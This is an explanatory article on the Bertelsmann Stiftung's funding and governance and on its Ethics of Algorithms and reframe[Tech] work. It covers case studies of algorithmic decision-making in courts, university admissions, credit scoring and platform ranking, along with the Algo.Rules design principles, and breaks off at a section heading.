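# The Bertelsmann Stiftung's Ethics of Algorithms project and AI policy work

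## What is the Bertelsmann Stiftung, and who stands behind its work on algorithms?

The Bertelsmann Stiftung is a private nonprofit foundation in Gütersloh, a town in north-western Germany. Reinhard Mohn founded it in 1977. Mohn took over his family's printing and publishing firm, Bertelsmann, in 1947 and turned it into one of the largest media companies in the world. The foundation's income still comes mainly from its stake in that company. Its staff work on schools, health care, democracy, the economy and Europe. Since 2017 a small team has also studied software that evaluates people, first under the name "Ethik der Algorithmen" (Ethics of Algorithms) and since September 2022 as "reframe[Tech] – Algorithms for the Common Good".

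The team studies algorithmic decision-making (ADM), the use of software to evaluate people or cases and to make or prepare decisions about them. An everyday German example, which also appears in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *More knowledge but still no clear standpoint* (2022), is the allocation of daycare places. Suppose more parents apply than a town has places. Officials choose criteria, such as whether a sibling already attends or whether both parents work. A program ranks the applications and matches children to centres, and the office sends out the offers, with or without reviewing the matches first. This counts as ADM whether the program only drafts the list or also sends the letters.

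### The foundation's money

The Bertelsmann Stiftung is an operating foundation, which means it spends its money mainly on its own projects and not on grants to others. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it designs, controls and finances these projects itself. In practice, people in Gütersloh and Berlin choose the research questions, pick the researchers and publish the findings.

In 2025 the foundation had 337 employees and spent €76.2 million. Of this, €42.9 million went to its own programmes and €13.5 million to affiliated bodies, including a think tank in Washington and the CHE, a centre for higher education policy. The algorithms project is part of Digitalization and the Common Good, the smallest of the foundation's six programmes. That programme spent €1.8 million, down from €1.9 million in 2024. This was about 4 percent of what all programmes and centres spent, and the algorithms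 project shared it with several others.

Bertelsmann shares brought the foundation €159.8 million in 2025, 95 percent of its income. It spent less than half of its income that year. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, its statutory accounts, counts expenses more broadly, at €80.4 million, and still shows a surplus of €87.2 million. The foundation put €55 million into a free reserve, which now stands at €775 million. The small budget for work on algorithms therefore reflects a choice of priorities rather than a shortage of money.

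### Who owns Bertelsmann, and who votes

Bertelsmann is a partnership limited by shares, a German legal form in which a general partner runs the business and shareholders supply capital. According to Bertelsmann's *Shareholder Structure*, four foundations indirectly hold 80.9 percent of the capital, and the Mohn family holds 19.1 percent. The four are the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the Reinhard Mohn Stiftung, the BVG-Stiftung and the BVG-Familienstiftung. The Bertelsmann Stiftung received its shares in 1993, when Reinhard Mohn transferred a large part of his own to it.

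The owners of Bertelsmann's capital receive dividends but have no votes. A separate company, Bertelsmann Verwaltungsgesellschaft (BVG), controls all the votes at the general meeting and in the general partner. Its stated task is to secure the continuity of the business and to look after the shareholder interests of the foundations and the family. *The Mohn family*, an online profile, lists three Mohns among the six members of BVG's governing body: Christoph, Brigitte and Liz. Christoph Mohn chairs the body and has a veto as chair.

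The dividend is modest for a group of this size. Bertelsmann's annual report, the *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, lists revenue of €18.96 billion, profit of about €1 billion and a dividend of €220 million. The foundation's €159.8 million would be a little under three-quarters of a dividend that size. All of the foundation's work, from monitoring daycare centres to publishing papers on AI law, depends on this yearly transfer.

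Several people hold office on both sides. The table lists posts as given in the foundation's annual report, except for Brigitte Mohn's role at BVG, which comes from the family profile.

| Person | Post in the foundation | Post at Bertelsmann or BVG |
|---|---|---|
| Brigitte Mohn | Chairs the executive board | Member of BVG's governing body |
| Christoph Mohn | Trustee | Chairs Bertelsmann's supervisory board and BVG's shareholders' meeting |
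| Liz Mohn | Honorary trustee | Member of the supervisory board, BVG shareholder |
| Bodo Uebber | Chairs the board of trustees | Member of the supervisory board, BVG shareholder |

The trustees advise and control the foundation's executive board, much as a supervisory board does in a German company. The foundation has no vote of its own in Bertelsmann, but some of the people who oversee Bertelsmann are also trustees. Most trustees come from elsewhere, and in 2025 they included the medical ethicist Alena Buyx, the former Spanish foreign minister Arancha González Laya and the director of the Zurich opera.

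Brigitte Mohn became chair of the executive board in August 2025, after Hannes Ametsreiter left. Andreas Pinkwart, an economics professor and former minister, joined the board on 1 July 2026, having been vice-chairman of the trustees until then. ntv's *Andreas Pinkwart wird Vorstand der Bertelsmann Stiftung* (2026) describes him as a politician of the liberal FDP. The third member, Wilhelm-Friedrich Uhr, has worked for the foundation for more than 25 years. In November the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) announced that Matthias Meis will join on 1 July 2027 and take over Uhr's duties, and that Uhr will leave the board at the end of that year and stay on as an adviser. Meis comes from the executive board of the Liz Mohn Foundation, so he too has ties to the Mohn family.

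### From a lunch talk to a project

On 22 November 2016, Katharina Zweig, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, gave a lunch talk at the foundation on algorithms and participation. Participation (*Teilhabe* in German) is a person's chance to take part in social, economic, cultural and political life. It became the standard for judging algorithms in the project's early working papers.

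*Algorithmen und Teilhabe* (Zweig, 2016) explains a problem with a program used in Oregon to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. When one person who reoffended is compared with one who did not, the program gives the reoffender the higher risk score in 72 of 100 such pairs. A program can do fairly well on this measure and still make many mistakes in court, where people are not sentenced in pairs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 offenders will reoffend, and judges treat the 200 with the highest scores as dangerous. Zweig showed that with a program of roughly this quality, only half of those 200 would be actual reoffenders. The other 100 would be false alarms, and 100 reoffenders would be missed. This happens because harmless people outnumber dangerous ones four to one, so even a moderate error rate among the harmless fills half the top of the list.

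Zweig also raised a fairness problem that better software would not solve. Someone imprisoned because of a forecast can never show that the forecast was wrong, and neither can someone denied a loan or a job interview. Among the benefits, Zweig listed software that shows foreign pupils German school terms in their own language, help for people with rare illnesses, and judgments that could be more objective than human ones, provided that the data are sound and somebody monitors the system.

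The proposed remedy was an "Algorithmen-TÜV", an independent, nonprofit testing office that would award a seal and was named after the German bodies that inspect cars. Zweig wanted it to examine as few systems as possible, since most algorithms are harmless and market competition or product liability deals with others. Each examined system would come with a leaflet, like those in medicine boxes, listing the system's purpose, assumptions and side effects.

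Some of this reappears in the foundation's later work, which includes an ethics label for AI. But Zweig's slides don't mention a planned project, so it would be too much to call the talk the project's origin. The slides do show how small the circle of people involved was. Zweig had just founded the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch with three others. One of them, Lorena Jaume-Palasí, worked at iRights.Lab, the Berlin think tank with which the foundation later published its design guidelines, the Algo.Rules.

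Ethics of Algorithms started in 2017. Konrad Lischka, a former journalist, and Ralph Müller-Eiselt, responsible for the foundation's digital work, shaped its first phase. Carla Hustedt later led it, and Lajla Fetic worked on the Algo.Rules and the label. *Bertelsmann Stiftung*, a portrait by DWIH New York, a German science office in the United States, describes a team of four researchers with three kinds of work: informing the public, giving the debate a factual basis, and testing solutions. In it, Hustedt argued that more diverse programming teams would not be enough to remove bias. She said oversight bodies and watchdog groups needed more legal powers and more money, and policymakers needed to know more about the subject.

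The team addressed the public first of all through a blog, Algorithmenethik, and a newsletter, "Erlesenes", a German pun on "things read" and "choice items". The successor project, reframe[Tech], took over both. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Team & Contact* page describes "Erlesenes" as a fortnightly selection of studies, journalism and opinion on algorithms and AI, along with amusing finds from social media, and lists a separate monthly newsletter on the project's own activities. Blog posts now appear on reframe[Tech]'s site, which also carries articles from before the name change.

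In 2019 Müller-Eiselt and Jörg Dräger, then a member of the foundation's executive board, published *Wir und die intelligenten Maschinen* ("We and the Intelligent Machines") with DVA, an imprint of Bertelsmann's own book group. The book probably reached a wider audience than the foundation's other work on algorithms. Its main argument is that algorithms can make a society fairer or more unequal, depending on the goals people set for them and not on the technology. Müller-Eiselt and Dräger describe the gains and dangers in fields such as medicine, schooling and policing, and conclude that the public has to debate the purposes of such systems and the state has to check them. They are more hopeful than many digital rights groups, but they leave open the hardest question, which is who sets the goals when a company owns the system and has no reason to consult the public.

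### Why the project changed its name, and whether it still runs

The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *“Ethics of Algorithms” is now “reframe[Tech]”* explains why the foundation ended Ethics of Algorithms. According to the team, much had been published on ethics in the preceding years, but in practice people still dismissed the risks. Companies built the important technologies almost entirely for profit and efficiency, while uses in the public interest went unrealized. The debate had also moved from Berlin to Brussels, where lawmakers were working on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The team wrote that society now needed "concrete and binding efforts" to put ethical principles into practice.

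According to the notice, civil society groups, the team's own allies, had become effective at warning but rarely offered a picture of a good digital future and a way to get there. The new project, led by Julia Gundlach, therefore took on two priorities for three years, reducing risks and finding uses for the common good. A page by Caritas, the Catholic welfare association, presents the project lead's view that welfare organisations still rarely use AI and should soon change that.

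The rise of chatbots then led the team to revise its strategy in 2024. It explained in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Strategy update from reframe[Tech]* that it had once needed to tell people why AI mattered, but now needed to stop them from talking only about generative AI. Its tone towards large technology companies also became much sharper. The team set four aims for the next eighteen months: public and decentralised digital infrastructure, AI skills in public administration, a workable application of the AI Act in Germany, and help for social services that want to use digital tools. Software that judges individuals, which had been the starting point in 2017, was now one of several concerns.

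EuroStack, a study of how Europe could build its own digital infrastructure, began inside reframe[Tech]. The foundation has since transferred the initiative to its Europe's Future programme, where a new European Network for Technological Resilience and Sovereignty continues it. Martin Hullin, who directed the digital programme until June 2025, has also moved to Europe's Future, and *Why Europe could benefit from the end of the AI hype* (Schwab and Hullin, 2026) lists both writers under that programme. As director of the network, Hullin is the contact for the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Most Europeans support homegrown digital alternatives* (2026), a survey released in November. In it, 67 percent of respondents across the EU preferred European AI tools, social media and cloud services, provided that these work about as well as the ones they use.

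The sovereignty work has a new home, and the rest of reframe[Tech] was still active earlier in 2026. In January its website listed seven people under the project's name, no longer including Gundlach, and two colleagues from the wider digital programme. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Publikationen* page for the project includes papers from 2026 on data law for municipalities and on decentralised social media. As of December 2026, it is uncertain whether reframe[Tech] will remain a separate project. The revised strategy's eighteen months ended by mid-2026 at the latest, and in July the foundation's new leadership announced a focus on young people and democracy, according to ntv's *Bertelsmann Stiftung setzt Fokus auf Jugend und Demokratie* (2026). Neither fact means that the project has closed.

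### The foundation's critics

People were accusing the foundation of undue political influence long before it began working on algorithms. The best-known attack is *Bertelsmannrepublik Deutschland* (2010) by the journalist Thomas Schuler. Schuler argued that the foundation makes policy, especially on education and the labour market, without a mandate from voters and with tax-privileged money. Because it runs only its own projects, it can also choose which answers the public hears. He also argued that the transfer of shares spared the Mohns inheritance tax while leaving them in control of the company. LobbyControl, a Cologne group that monitors lobbying, collects similar criticism in its online encyclopedia Lobbypedia.

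The foundation responds in general terms, describing itself as nonprofit, nonpartisan and open about its finances. It is open to a degree, since its accounts are public and its annual report names the trustees' posts at Bertelsmann. It can hardly deny wanting to influence politics, because the same report counts it as a success that the German government's coalition agreement took up EuroStack. The disagreement is over whether that influence is legitimate, and the ownership structure gives Schuler's case some support. Because BVG controls the votes, the family could give away most of the capital and still keep control, whatever its motive.

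The work on algorithms raises a narrower worry, because Bertelsmann has commercially provided some of the services that the project studied. By 2016, Arvato, its services division, had staff in Berlin reviewing posts for Facebook. Bertelsmann later moved that business into Majorel, a customer-service company that it sold in 2023. Arvato's financial arm, now called Riverty, owned a credit agency that scored consumers, until it sold a majority of that business to the data company Experian in 2020. During those years, the foundation was publishing on automated judgments about people and on platforms that sort public debate. In January 2025, Bertelsmann announced plans to work with OpenAI to spread the use of AI across the group.

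Bertelsmann also lobbies on AI policy. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) lists a responsible and innovation-friendly data and AI policy among its main aims, along with media financing and the protection of intellectual property. Riverty and Arvato Systems have their own entries.

None of this shows that the company changed a finding. Evidence of that would be something like a withdrawn paper, an altered draft or a former employee's account, which registers and balance sheets don't contain. One possible conflict of interest is that the foundation might go easy on credit scoring because it is funded by dividends from a company that sells credit scores. Another is that Bertelsmann is a media group that competes with Google and Meta for advertising and attention. When reframe[Tech] calls for public alternatives to the dominant technology companies,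 it takes a position that suits Bertelsmann but that many independent researchers share. Nobody would have to pressure the authors to take such a position, so this kind of influence is very hard to prove or rule out.

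## What did its studies find about algorithms that judge people and shape public debate?

The project began with case studies. *When Machines Judge People* (Lischka and Klingel 2017), published in German as *Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten*, described nine uses of software to evaluate people or places, most of them American. Germany had few examples at the time, as its courts used no risk forecasts and only 60 of its 1,000 largest companies used software to select job applicants. The project wanted the paper to help Germans learn from foreign experience before such software spread.

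Each of the nine cases illustrates a typical fault and something that needs to be done about it, although Lischka and Klingel note that real systems often have several of these faults at once. Because the cases were picked as illustrations, they can show how a fault arises but not how common it is.

| Need for action | What can go wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure falsifiability | The system can discover only some of its own mistakes | Reoffending forecasts in US courts |
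| Ensure proper use | An institution uses forecasts for a purpose the developers never intended | Forecasts of individual criminal behaviour |
| Choose the right approach | Making one step more efficient distracts from whether the whole approach suits the problem | Lead poisoning forecasts in Chicago |
| Make concepts measurable | Ideas such as poverty are hard to turn into numbers | Poverty maps from satellite images |
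| Evaluate comprehensively | A system spreads before anyone has debated or checked its effects | Face recognition |
| Keep systems diverse | A few programs dominate a field and people cannot avoid them | Personality tests for job applicants |
| Make checks possible | Outsiders cannot find out whether the system is fair | French university admissions |
| Consider social effects | The system and its surroundings change each other | Burglary forecasts by location |
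| Prevent misuse | People use a handy score to answer unrelated questions | US credit scoring |

The court example shows how a forecast can seem more accurate than it is. COMPAS, a commercial program that many US courts use, scores defendants from 1 to 10 using 137 questions. Judges tend to imprison people with high scores. Prison can itself make people more likely to reoffend, for instance because of the people they meet there, and the records then seem to confirm the forecast. Lischka and Klingel suggest that courts could give high scorers parole with intensive supervision, which would leave some chance of finding out that a forecast was wrong.

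COMPAS also exposed a conflict between two ideas of fairness. The news organisation ProPublica checked the scores of about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and found that Black people were wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend twice as often as white people. The program's defenders replied that Black defendants reoffended at a higher rate overall.

An invented example shows how both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a program flags 60 percent of the reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, including 200 of the 500 who don't reoffend, or 40 percent. In the second it flags 200 people, including 80 of the 800 who don't reoffend, or 10 percent. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people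 who don't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first. Lischka and Klingel conclude that society should debate which standard is fair before courts use such a program, because otherwise a few designers decide.

### French university admissions

In 2009 the French education ministry introduced Admission Post-Bac (APB), a program that assigned school leavers to university courses. In 2015 it handled about 740,000 pupils and more than 11,000 courses. Sixty percent of applicants got their first choice, and another 22 percent got their second or third.

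Each applicant ranked up to 24 courses. If a course had enough places, everyone who put it first got in. If it did not, APB sorted the applicants by these rules, in this order:

1. People who had finished school in the university's own education district came first.
2. Next came the applicant's relative preference, which is the course's position on the list once all courses with enough places are taken off it.
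3. Then came the course's position on the full list.
4. A lottery settled the remaining ties.

Once applicants had a place, APB deleted every course lower on their list.

France's elite institutions are mainly in Paris, so the district rule gave pupils from the nearby districts of Créteil and Versailles much better chances than pupils from Marseille or Lyon, whatever their qualifications. Because housing around Paris is expensive, the rule also favoured richer families. Some parents moved shortly before the final exams to get their children into the right district.

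The deletion rule also encouraged applicants to put popular courses at the top of their lists, even if they were not especially keen on them. Anyone who ranked a safe course above a popular one would get the safe course and lose the popular one. This inflated demand and made the lottery harder to win. It also makes the 60 percent figure hard to interpret, because the first course on a list was not always the one the applicant wanted most.

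The details became public only after a legal dispute. Droits des lycéens, a pupils' association, requested the code in January 2016. The ministry waited until that year's deadlines had passed and released a diagram in June. In October it sent the code by post, printed on paper and without an explanation of the variables. The association put the pages online and asked volunteers to help decipher them.

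Lischka and Klingel use APB to show why outsiders must be able to check a system. Nobody could tell whether the ministry had overlooked the effect of the district rule or had accepted it to serve another goal. Whether the rule needed a correction or a public debate depended on which it was.

Another argument against full openness in this case is that people who know the criteria can game them. Lischka and Klingel accept that independent experts could check some systems without every detail being published. They find the ministry's fear of hackers less convincing, because programmers can fix weak points once someone has found them. France replaced APB with a new platform, Parcoursup, in 2018.

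### Credit scores in the United States

A credit score estimates whether someone will repay a loan. In the US, insurers and employers also use credit information for purposes that have little to do with loans. According to Lischka and Klingel, a below-average score could add up to $1,301 a year to the price of car insurance, however well the person drove. In some states, a bad score could cost a driver more than a drink-driving conviction. In a 2012 survey, 47 percent of personnel departments checked the credit of at least some job applicants. In another survey, one in ten unemployed respondents had been refused a job because of their credit report. Someone who loses a job and falls behind on payments may then find it harder to get the next one. Lischka and Klingel call this misuse because a disadvantage in one part of life spreads to others.

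The data behind credit scores were often wrong or missing. In a Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 people checked their credit reports. Twenty-six percent found errors, 21 percent obtained a correction, and 13 percent received a different score as a result. About 70 million Americans had no score, or a poor one based on very little information. A Federal Reserve study using data from 2003 and 2004 found little or no evidence that the scores worked as a stand-in for race, but some evidence that they disadvantaged young people, whose credit histories are short.

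More data can close some of these gaps. When researchers added electricity and telephone payments, 25 percent of people with thin files moved into a better risk category and only 6 percent into a worse one. Some newer lenders used far more data. ZestFinance used up to 10,000 data points per applicant and found that people who write in capital letters are riskier borrowers. Its founder admitted that the company did not know why. Such methods might give loans to people whom older models exclude, but they might also penalise people with writing disabilities. There were no systematic independent studies of these effects.

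American law did not stop the misuse. It regulates scores for individuals, so credit bureaus also sold "marketing scores" for a household or a block of houses. These scores reveal nearly as much about a person but arguably fall outside the law.

Lischka and Klingel describe a 2014 German ruling that allowed Schufa, a private credit bureau, to keep its formula secret. In 2023, the European Court of Justice strengthened the position of people with bad scores by ruling that a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The passage on Germany does not mention the credit agency that Bertelsmann owned at the time. This omission proves little, because the passage is only two paragraphs long and the paper is critical of credit scoring in general.

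### A score for the scorers

A list of faults doesn't tell an inspector which system to examine first. Vieth and Wagner (2017), in *Teilhabe, ausgerechnet* ("Participation, calculated"), proposed a quick way to estimate how strongly a system could affect participation, for better or worse. They start with two yes-or-no filters. Is it a digital decision system, and does it evaluate people? If either answer is no, the result is zero. Otherwise the system gets between 0 and 2 points on each of seven criteria:

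TWP = VA1 × VA2 × (A1 + A2 + SE1 + SE2 + K1 + K2 + K3)

TWP stands for the potential effect on participation, and VA1 and VA2 are the filters, each worth 0 or 1. The other letters stand for three groups of criteria: the actors behind the system (A), its place in society (SE) and its consequences (K). The highest possible score is 14. Vieth and Wagner scored predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime, as follows.

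| Criterion | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Competition | 2 | The police have a monopoly on the use of force |
| A2 Dependency | 2 | Everyone depends on public safety |
| SE1 Self-determination | 0.5 | Officers still make some decisions themselves |
| SE2 Adaptation | 1 | People will probably treat the forecasts as authoritative |
| K1 Reach | 1 | Only a few cities are running pilot projects |
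| K2 System change | 2 | The software could change how the police work |
| K3 Discrimination | 2 | It could reduce discrimination or entrench it |

Predictive policing scored a total of 10.5, which makes it a priority for closer study. Work through online platforms scored 7.5, and car insurance that tracks how people drive scored 2.5. A spell-checker scored zero because it doesn't evaluate people.

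The filters have a large effect on the result. The foundation's preface to the paper describes the policing software as forecasting burglaries street by street. Lischka and Klingel say that Precobs, a German program of this type, uses no information on offenders or victims. If this means that the software rates places rather than people, the score drops from 10.5 to zero.

Missing information also distorts the score, because a criterion counts as zero if a quick check cannot settle it. For this reason, platform work got no points for reach. A company could therefore lower its score by hiding how many people its software affects.

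Vieth and Wagner intended the method for comparing systems and warned against treating any fixed score as proof that a system matters. In their English summary, *Calculating participation* (2017), they suggest that users might set aside systems that score below 3, but they leave the threshold open. They also recommend that several people score the same system and discuss their differences. This may be the best use of the method, since an inspector learns more from the reasons for a score than from the total.

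### Errors that nobody can repair later

In *Wo Maschinen irren können* ("Where machines can err", 2018), Katharina Zweig, Sarah Fischer and Konrad Lischka examined who is responsible for errors as a system moves from design to use. In the case of a program that forecasts reoffending, researchers develop a general method for finding patterns, and programmers turn it into software. Police and courts collect the records. A data scientist decides which records to use, chooses a method and trains the system. A judge interprets the score and acts on it. Afterwards, the authority that runs the system should evaluate the results, and journalists or researchers can check them from outside. Everyone in this chain relies on others' earlier work, so it is easy to pass on the blame.

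Leaving the final decision to a human, such as a judge, is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Zweig, Fischer and Lischka point out that people who use algorithms to assess others may have to decide faster than before. They also have to check the computer's suggestions critically without knowing exactly how it works.

Some errors made early in a system's development stay in it permanently. Police records list only the offences that police know about. If officers patrol one district more heavily, more of its residents will appear in the records, and a program trained on those records will rate those residents as riskier. A data scientist cannot solve this with a better method, because the unrecorded crimes are missing from the data. An evaluation that counts new arrests won't reveal the problem either, and may even find the forecasts accurate, because the same patrols produce those arrests.

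Tests of burglary forecasts have a similar weakness. Employees of Predpol, an American supplier, found that its software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did. But they compared it with only four analysts, whose skill was unknown. An evaluation of another program in 2011 found no statistical evidence that it reduced crime. Even when burglaries fall in a heavily patrolled area, the burglars may have gone elsewhere.

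### How many such systems Europe has

The foundation and AlgorithmWatch, the watchdog group that Zweig had helped to found, published two reports on where European authorities and companies were using ADM, both called *Automating Society*. The 2019 edition covered 12 EU countries. The 2020 edition, which Fischer co-edited, covered 16 European countries and more than 100 uses. Researchers and journalists in each country gathered examples from areas such as welfare, policing and health care.

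The reports showed that automated decision-making (ADM) was no longer mainly an American phenomenon, as it had seemed in 2017. They can't show how fast it was spreading, because the second edition covered more countries and the researchers could include only the systems they found. A country with more examples may have used more ADM, or its authorities may have been more open about it.

### Platforms and public debate

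Software also selects which posts and news stories people see. Vieth and Wagner give the example of Twitter's "trending topics". Many people thought this list showed what society was talking about, and some adapted their behaviour to it, although outsiders did not know how Twitter compiled it.

Lischka and Christian Stöcker, a professor of digital communication in Hamburg, studied such rankings in *Digitale Öffentlichkeit* ("The digital public", 2017). A newspaper editor can choose a story because it is important, but a platform cannot measure importance directly, so it relies on reactions such as clicks, comments and shares. People often react fastest to what makes them angry or surprised, so these rankings can favour emotional posts over sober ones. Lischka and Stöcker thought this could deepen political divisions, but they did not regard platforms as the decisive influence on public opinion,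 since most Germans also used other news sources.

Later experiments support the claim about emotional posts more clearly than the one about political divisions. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a simple chronological feed. The ranking showed users more angry posts and more posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Facebook took emergency measures against misinformation during part of that period, so its usual ranking might have had a larger effect.

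Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change by moving hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,200 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days. This changed how warmly users felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Ranking can thus affect political hostility, but the effect over ten days was small, and nobody has run such an experiment over several years.

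The foundation continued this work in a separate project, Upgrade Democracy, which deals with disinformation and the use of generative AI to produce it. In a survey the project published in 2024, 84 percent of people in Germany called deliberate falsehoods online a big or very big problem for society. This figure measures concern about the falsehoods, not how many people believe them.

A 2026 reframe[Tech] report examined decentralised social media, where many operators run connected networks and no single company has to set the ranking for everyone. If Lischka and Stöcker were right about the incentives, this could help, because an operator that doesn't depend on advertising has less reason to seek reactions. But users can spread anger even without a ranking, and small operators may have little money for removing harmful posts.

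A 2026 brief by the foundation and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, covers a more hopeful subject, with 50 uses of AI in citizen participation from 22 countries. For example, if a city receives thousands of comments on a plan, software can group and summarise them so that officials can consider more of them. Errors are a concern here too, because officials who read only the summary won't know about an unusual objection if the software leaves it out. The examples show what governments are trying, but not whether citizens gained more influence.

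### What people know about algorithms

The foundation also wanted to know whether the public could follow this debate. *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen weiß und denkt* (Fischer and Petersen, 2018) reported on a representative survey of about 1,200 people in Germany by the Allensbach polling institute. Almost half associated nothing with the word "algorithm". Nearly as many could not decide whether algorithms brought more opportunities or more risks, and about four in five preferred to be judged by humans. In *Wir und die Algorithmen*, a talk for the foundation, Müller-Eiselt (2020) summed up the German attitude as ignorance, unease and indecision.

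In 2019 the foundation published a survey of 10,960 people in all 28 countries then in the EU, which found similar levels of knowledge about algorithms but more positive attitudes. Forty-eight percent did not know what an algorithm was. Forty-six percent saw more advantages than disadvantages in algorithms, while 20 percent saw more disadvantages. Three-quarters wanted stricter controls.

By 2022, 81 percent of respondents in Germany were familiar with the word "algorithm", up from 72 percent, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung. People also felt more confident about it, and 60 percent claimed at least a rough understanding of algorithms. But these figures are self-reported, so they don't show that more people could explain how a credit score works or notice when one was wrong.

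For *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism* (2021), researchers asked 3,086 people in Germany how often algorithms make mistakes when they predict loan defaults, reoffending, the suitability of job applicants and health behaviour. Most guessed too low, and they were willing to accept even fewer errors than they guessed. The public may therefore tolerate such systems partly because it overestimates their accuracy.

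## How did it propose to keep such systems in check?

In May 2018 the project, which had been describing the faults of such systems, began collecting remedies. In *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* ("So that machines serve people"), Krüger and Lischka (2018) sorted the existing proposals for controlling ADM into four fields of action. An English edition, *Machines in the Service of Humankind*, followed in November.

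One area the proposals cover is a system's goals. For example, a city that uses software to assign pupils to secondary schools has usually already decided to share out existing places rather than create more. Krüger and Lischka want whoever commissions such a system to draw up an interest matrix, which lists the groups with a stake, what each wants and which goals the software could pursue. The matrix lets parents see which groups lost out, though it doesn't resolve the conflicts between them.

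Another field is how well a system carries out its goals, which would be checked mainly through audits. Auditors can check the design and logic of a simple program directly. With a system that learns from data, they also have to compare its inputs with its outputs, and they need to know the underlying data to interpret the results. Because this takes a lot of work, Krüger and Lischka would rank systems by risk and begin with the most dangerous. For individuals, they suggest counterfactual explanations. For example, a bank would tell a rejected customer how much higher their income would have to be to get the loan. This is useful to the customer, but it doesn't show whether the bank's data were correct or whether income should count for so much.

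Krüger and Lischka also worry about monopolies, since private companies hold most of the data and expertise. They propose using the state's buying power to counter this. Public bodies could limit their purchases to systems that outsiders can audit, that come with an impact assessment and that use open technology.

The last field is the legal and institutional framework. They propose an agency for algorithmic systems that would advise, certify and approve. They also want existing authorities to build expertise, because someone who checks software for the pharmaceutical industry has to know about drugs.

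Krüger and Lischka admit that many of these proposals lacked detail and a clear division of tasks. They also prefer checking existing strategies and laws to hasty new regulation. They already see a gap in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people specific rights when software decides entirely alone, but most systems only support a human decision.

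They noted that nobody had yet analysed the gaps in the law systematically. The foundation did part of this work in 2020 with *Automatisch erlaubt?* ("Automatically allowed?"), a legal review of five applications of algorithms. Hiring shows why a review was needed. German law forbids employers to reject people because of their sex or ethnic origin, whether a person or a program makes the choice. But rejected applicants who sue must first present facts that suggest discrimination, and they can hardly do that if they don't know that software ranked them.

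### Nine rules for everyone involved

Before drafting its own rules, the project looked at what others had written. Rohde (2018), in *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes*, compared three sets of principles in English:

- The US policy council of the ACM, an association of computer scientists, had published seven. Rohde praised them for covering data and appeals as well as programming, but found them abstract.
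- The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to human survival, had published the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. They include human dignity and rights, but rarely make clear who has to act.
- FAT/ML, a research conference on fairness in machine learning, had published five, with questions for developers to answer during design, before launch and after launch. Rohde considered these the most practical, but they address only developers and leave out security and data protection.

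None of the three explained how its principles could become binding or provided for banning a system that failed to meet them. A company had no strong reason to test thoroughly if doing so would delay a profitable launch.

The foundation and iRights.Lab began drafting the *Algo.Rules* at a workshop in May 2018. Over the summer they consulted 40 experts from politics, business, research and civil society. They held another workshop in the autumn and opened the draft to online comments at the end of the year. A separate study of professional codes, including the Hippocratic Oath and the German press code, had found that such codes succeed partly because many people help to write them. The final text is dated 7 March 2019.

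The nine rules in Algo.Rules' *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems* apply only to systems that significantly affect people's lives or society. They are meant for managers, data collectors, designers and users as well as programmers. The table puts each rule into plainer words and applies it to a program that ranks job applicants.

| Rule | What it requires | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
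| 1. Strengthen competency | People who build, run or choose the system understand how it works and what it can do to others | Recruiters learn what the score measures and how often it is wrong |
| 2. Define responsibilities | A person or organisation answers for the effects and cannot shift the blame to the software, its users or the people it judges | The employer names a manager who answers for the rankings |
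| 3. Document goals and anticipated impact | Before launch, those in charge write down the goals, data and likely effects, including the risk of discrimination | The employer states whether a "good" applicant is one who will stay long or one who will sell a lot |
| 4. Guarantee security | Developers test the system in a protected setting and secure it against attack and manipulation | Nobody can secretly raise a friend's score |
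| 5. Provide labelling | People can tell that a decision or forecast comes from software | The employer mentions the program in the job advertisement |
| 6. Ensure intelligibility | The public can read a simple account of the data, the model and the effects, and developers choose a simpler system if it works about as well | The employer uses a short list of criteria if it predicts as well as a complex model |
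| 7. Safeguard manageability | People can change the system for as long as it runs, and otherwise do not use it | Staff can correct the program, or switch it off and read applications themselves |
| 8. Monitor impact | Those in charge regularly check the results, and outside experts can audit them | An auditor compares how the program ranks men and women with similar qualifications |
| 9. Establish complaint mechanisms | People can easily get an explanation and file a complaint | A rejected applicant learns which factors counted and asks for a review |

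Rule 8 is harder to follow than it looks because rejected applicants get no chance to prove a low score wrong. To find out whether the ranking works, the employer would have to hire some applicants the program ranked low.

Algo.Rules calls its nine rules formal criteria, not moral norms. They set out what people must document, explain and check, but not which goals are good. The foundation and iRights.Lab argue that this makes the rules usable in different cultures and provides a basis for both ethical debate and law enforcement. The distinction isn't absolute, since the introduction appeals to human rights and rule 3 mentions discrimination.

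Suppose an employer wants people who will stay for ten years, so its program ranks parents of small children lower. If the employer documented and explained this goal, monitored the program and answered every complaint, it could still follow all nine rules. Rohde had instead recommended a catalogue that also covers moral quality and allows for bans. The Algo.Rules adopted only a little of this. Under rule 7, nobody should use a system that people can't control, but there is no penalty for doing so.

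### Turning the rules into questions

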